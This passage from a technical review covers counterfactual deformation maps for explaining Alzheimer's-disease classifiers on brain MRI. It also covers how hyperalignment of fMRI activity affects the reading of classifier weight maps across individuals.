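The term with $f$ pushes the output towards the opposite label. The three penalties $R_q$ discourage folds, keep the deformation small, and confine it to a chosen region, here the brain. The program starts with no deformation and stops as soon as the label changes, which takes about eight seconds per scan. The attribution map shows how far each voxel had to move.

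For healthy people the network had labelled correctly, most of the movement was in the temporal lobes. The program also changed the size of the ventricles and the thickness of the cortex in the temporal lobe. Each map therefore shows changes in shape that would have led the network to diagnose Alzheimer's disease in that particular person. A group map doesn't show the direction or size of the change that would alter a diagnosis.

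In another experiment, Peters and colleagues let the program deform only one named region at a time. Few of these deformations changed the label, which suggests that the network combines evidence from separate regions. An average map with several peaks would look the same whether one region was enough or the network needed them all.

The maps were also fairly repeatable. Across four networks that differed only in their starting weights, the maps of the same scan had a structural similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical. The penalties probably raised this similarity, because they make every map smooth and leave much of it near zero.

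They also limit what the method can find. A deformation confined to the brain can't show that a network relies on the skull, as some of Tinauer and colleagues' networks did. A smooth warp moves tissue without changing its brightness, so it also can't directly show that a network relies on brightness, such as the darker or lighter tissue that iron produces. An ordinary attribution map can pick up both. The program follows the slope of the objective from a single starting point, so it may also miss a smaller warp that would have worked.

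A single deformation map needs no template, but Peters and colleagues used one to summarise the maps of 235 people. They registered the difference between each person's original and deformed scans to an average brain, then averaged the absolute values. The average was highest in the temporal lobes and around the ventricles. It favours edges, for the same reason that small misalignments show up most at edges in voxel-based morphometry. Averaging how far the deformation moved each point would avoid this.

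### Matching brains by their activity

For scans of brain activity, a template exists but can match the wrong things. This happened in the finger-movement study described earlier, where hyperalignment worked much better than anatomical alignment. James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment in 2011. The review *Hyperalignment* explains that the method treats the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, instead of as a picture of the brain.

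People first watch the same film in the scanner. Let $S$ be one person's responses, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, and $T$ the reference responses. *Through their eyes* describes the method as a search for a rotation $R$ and a scale $c$ that minimise

$$\lVert cSR - T \rVert^2.$$

*Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes how to build a template from the responses of a group who watched a nature documentary. One person's responses serve as the first reference. The program aligns the next person to it, averages the two, and continues until everyone has been included. It then aligns everyone to that average and averages again to get the final template. The researchers estimated the rotations from three parts of the film and tested them on the fourth, so the test data didn't influence the alignment.

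The benefit can be large. In the finger-movement study, accuracy across people nearly doubled, which supports the claim that people share a pattern of activity even if it sits in different places. In such a case, a group map based on anatomy could show only weak, smeared scores and lead a reader to conclude there was little to find.

The price is that a position in the shared space no longer corresponds to one place in the brain. Suppose that a linear classifier has weights $v$ in the shared space. Leaving out the scale, its output for a person with activity $x$ is

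$$z = v^{\mathsf T} R^{\mathsf T} x = (Rv)^{\mathsf T} x,$$

so the weights on that person's own voxels are $Rv$. With two voxels and $v = (1, 0)$, a person whose rotation changes nothing has the weights (1, 0). For a person whose rotation is 45 degrees, they are about (0.71, 0.71). The same classifier therefore has a different map in every brain, and each has to be read on that person's own anatomy. Averaging these maps in MNI space brings back the misalignment that hyperalignment avoided.

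Researchers can limit the mixing by calculating the rotations within small neighbourhoods. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* used neighbourhoods of 20 millimetres, so a peak in the shared space still indicates roughly which part of the cortex is involved. To provide the extra data the method requires, participants in that study spent about an hour in the scanner watching the second half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Hyperalignment isn't an option for the structural scans in most studies of Alzheimer's disease and brain age, because those scans contain no record of activity to match.
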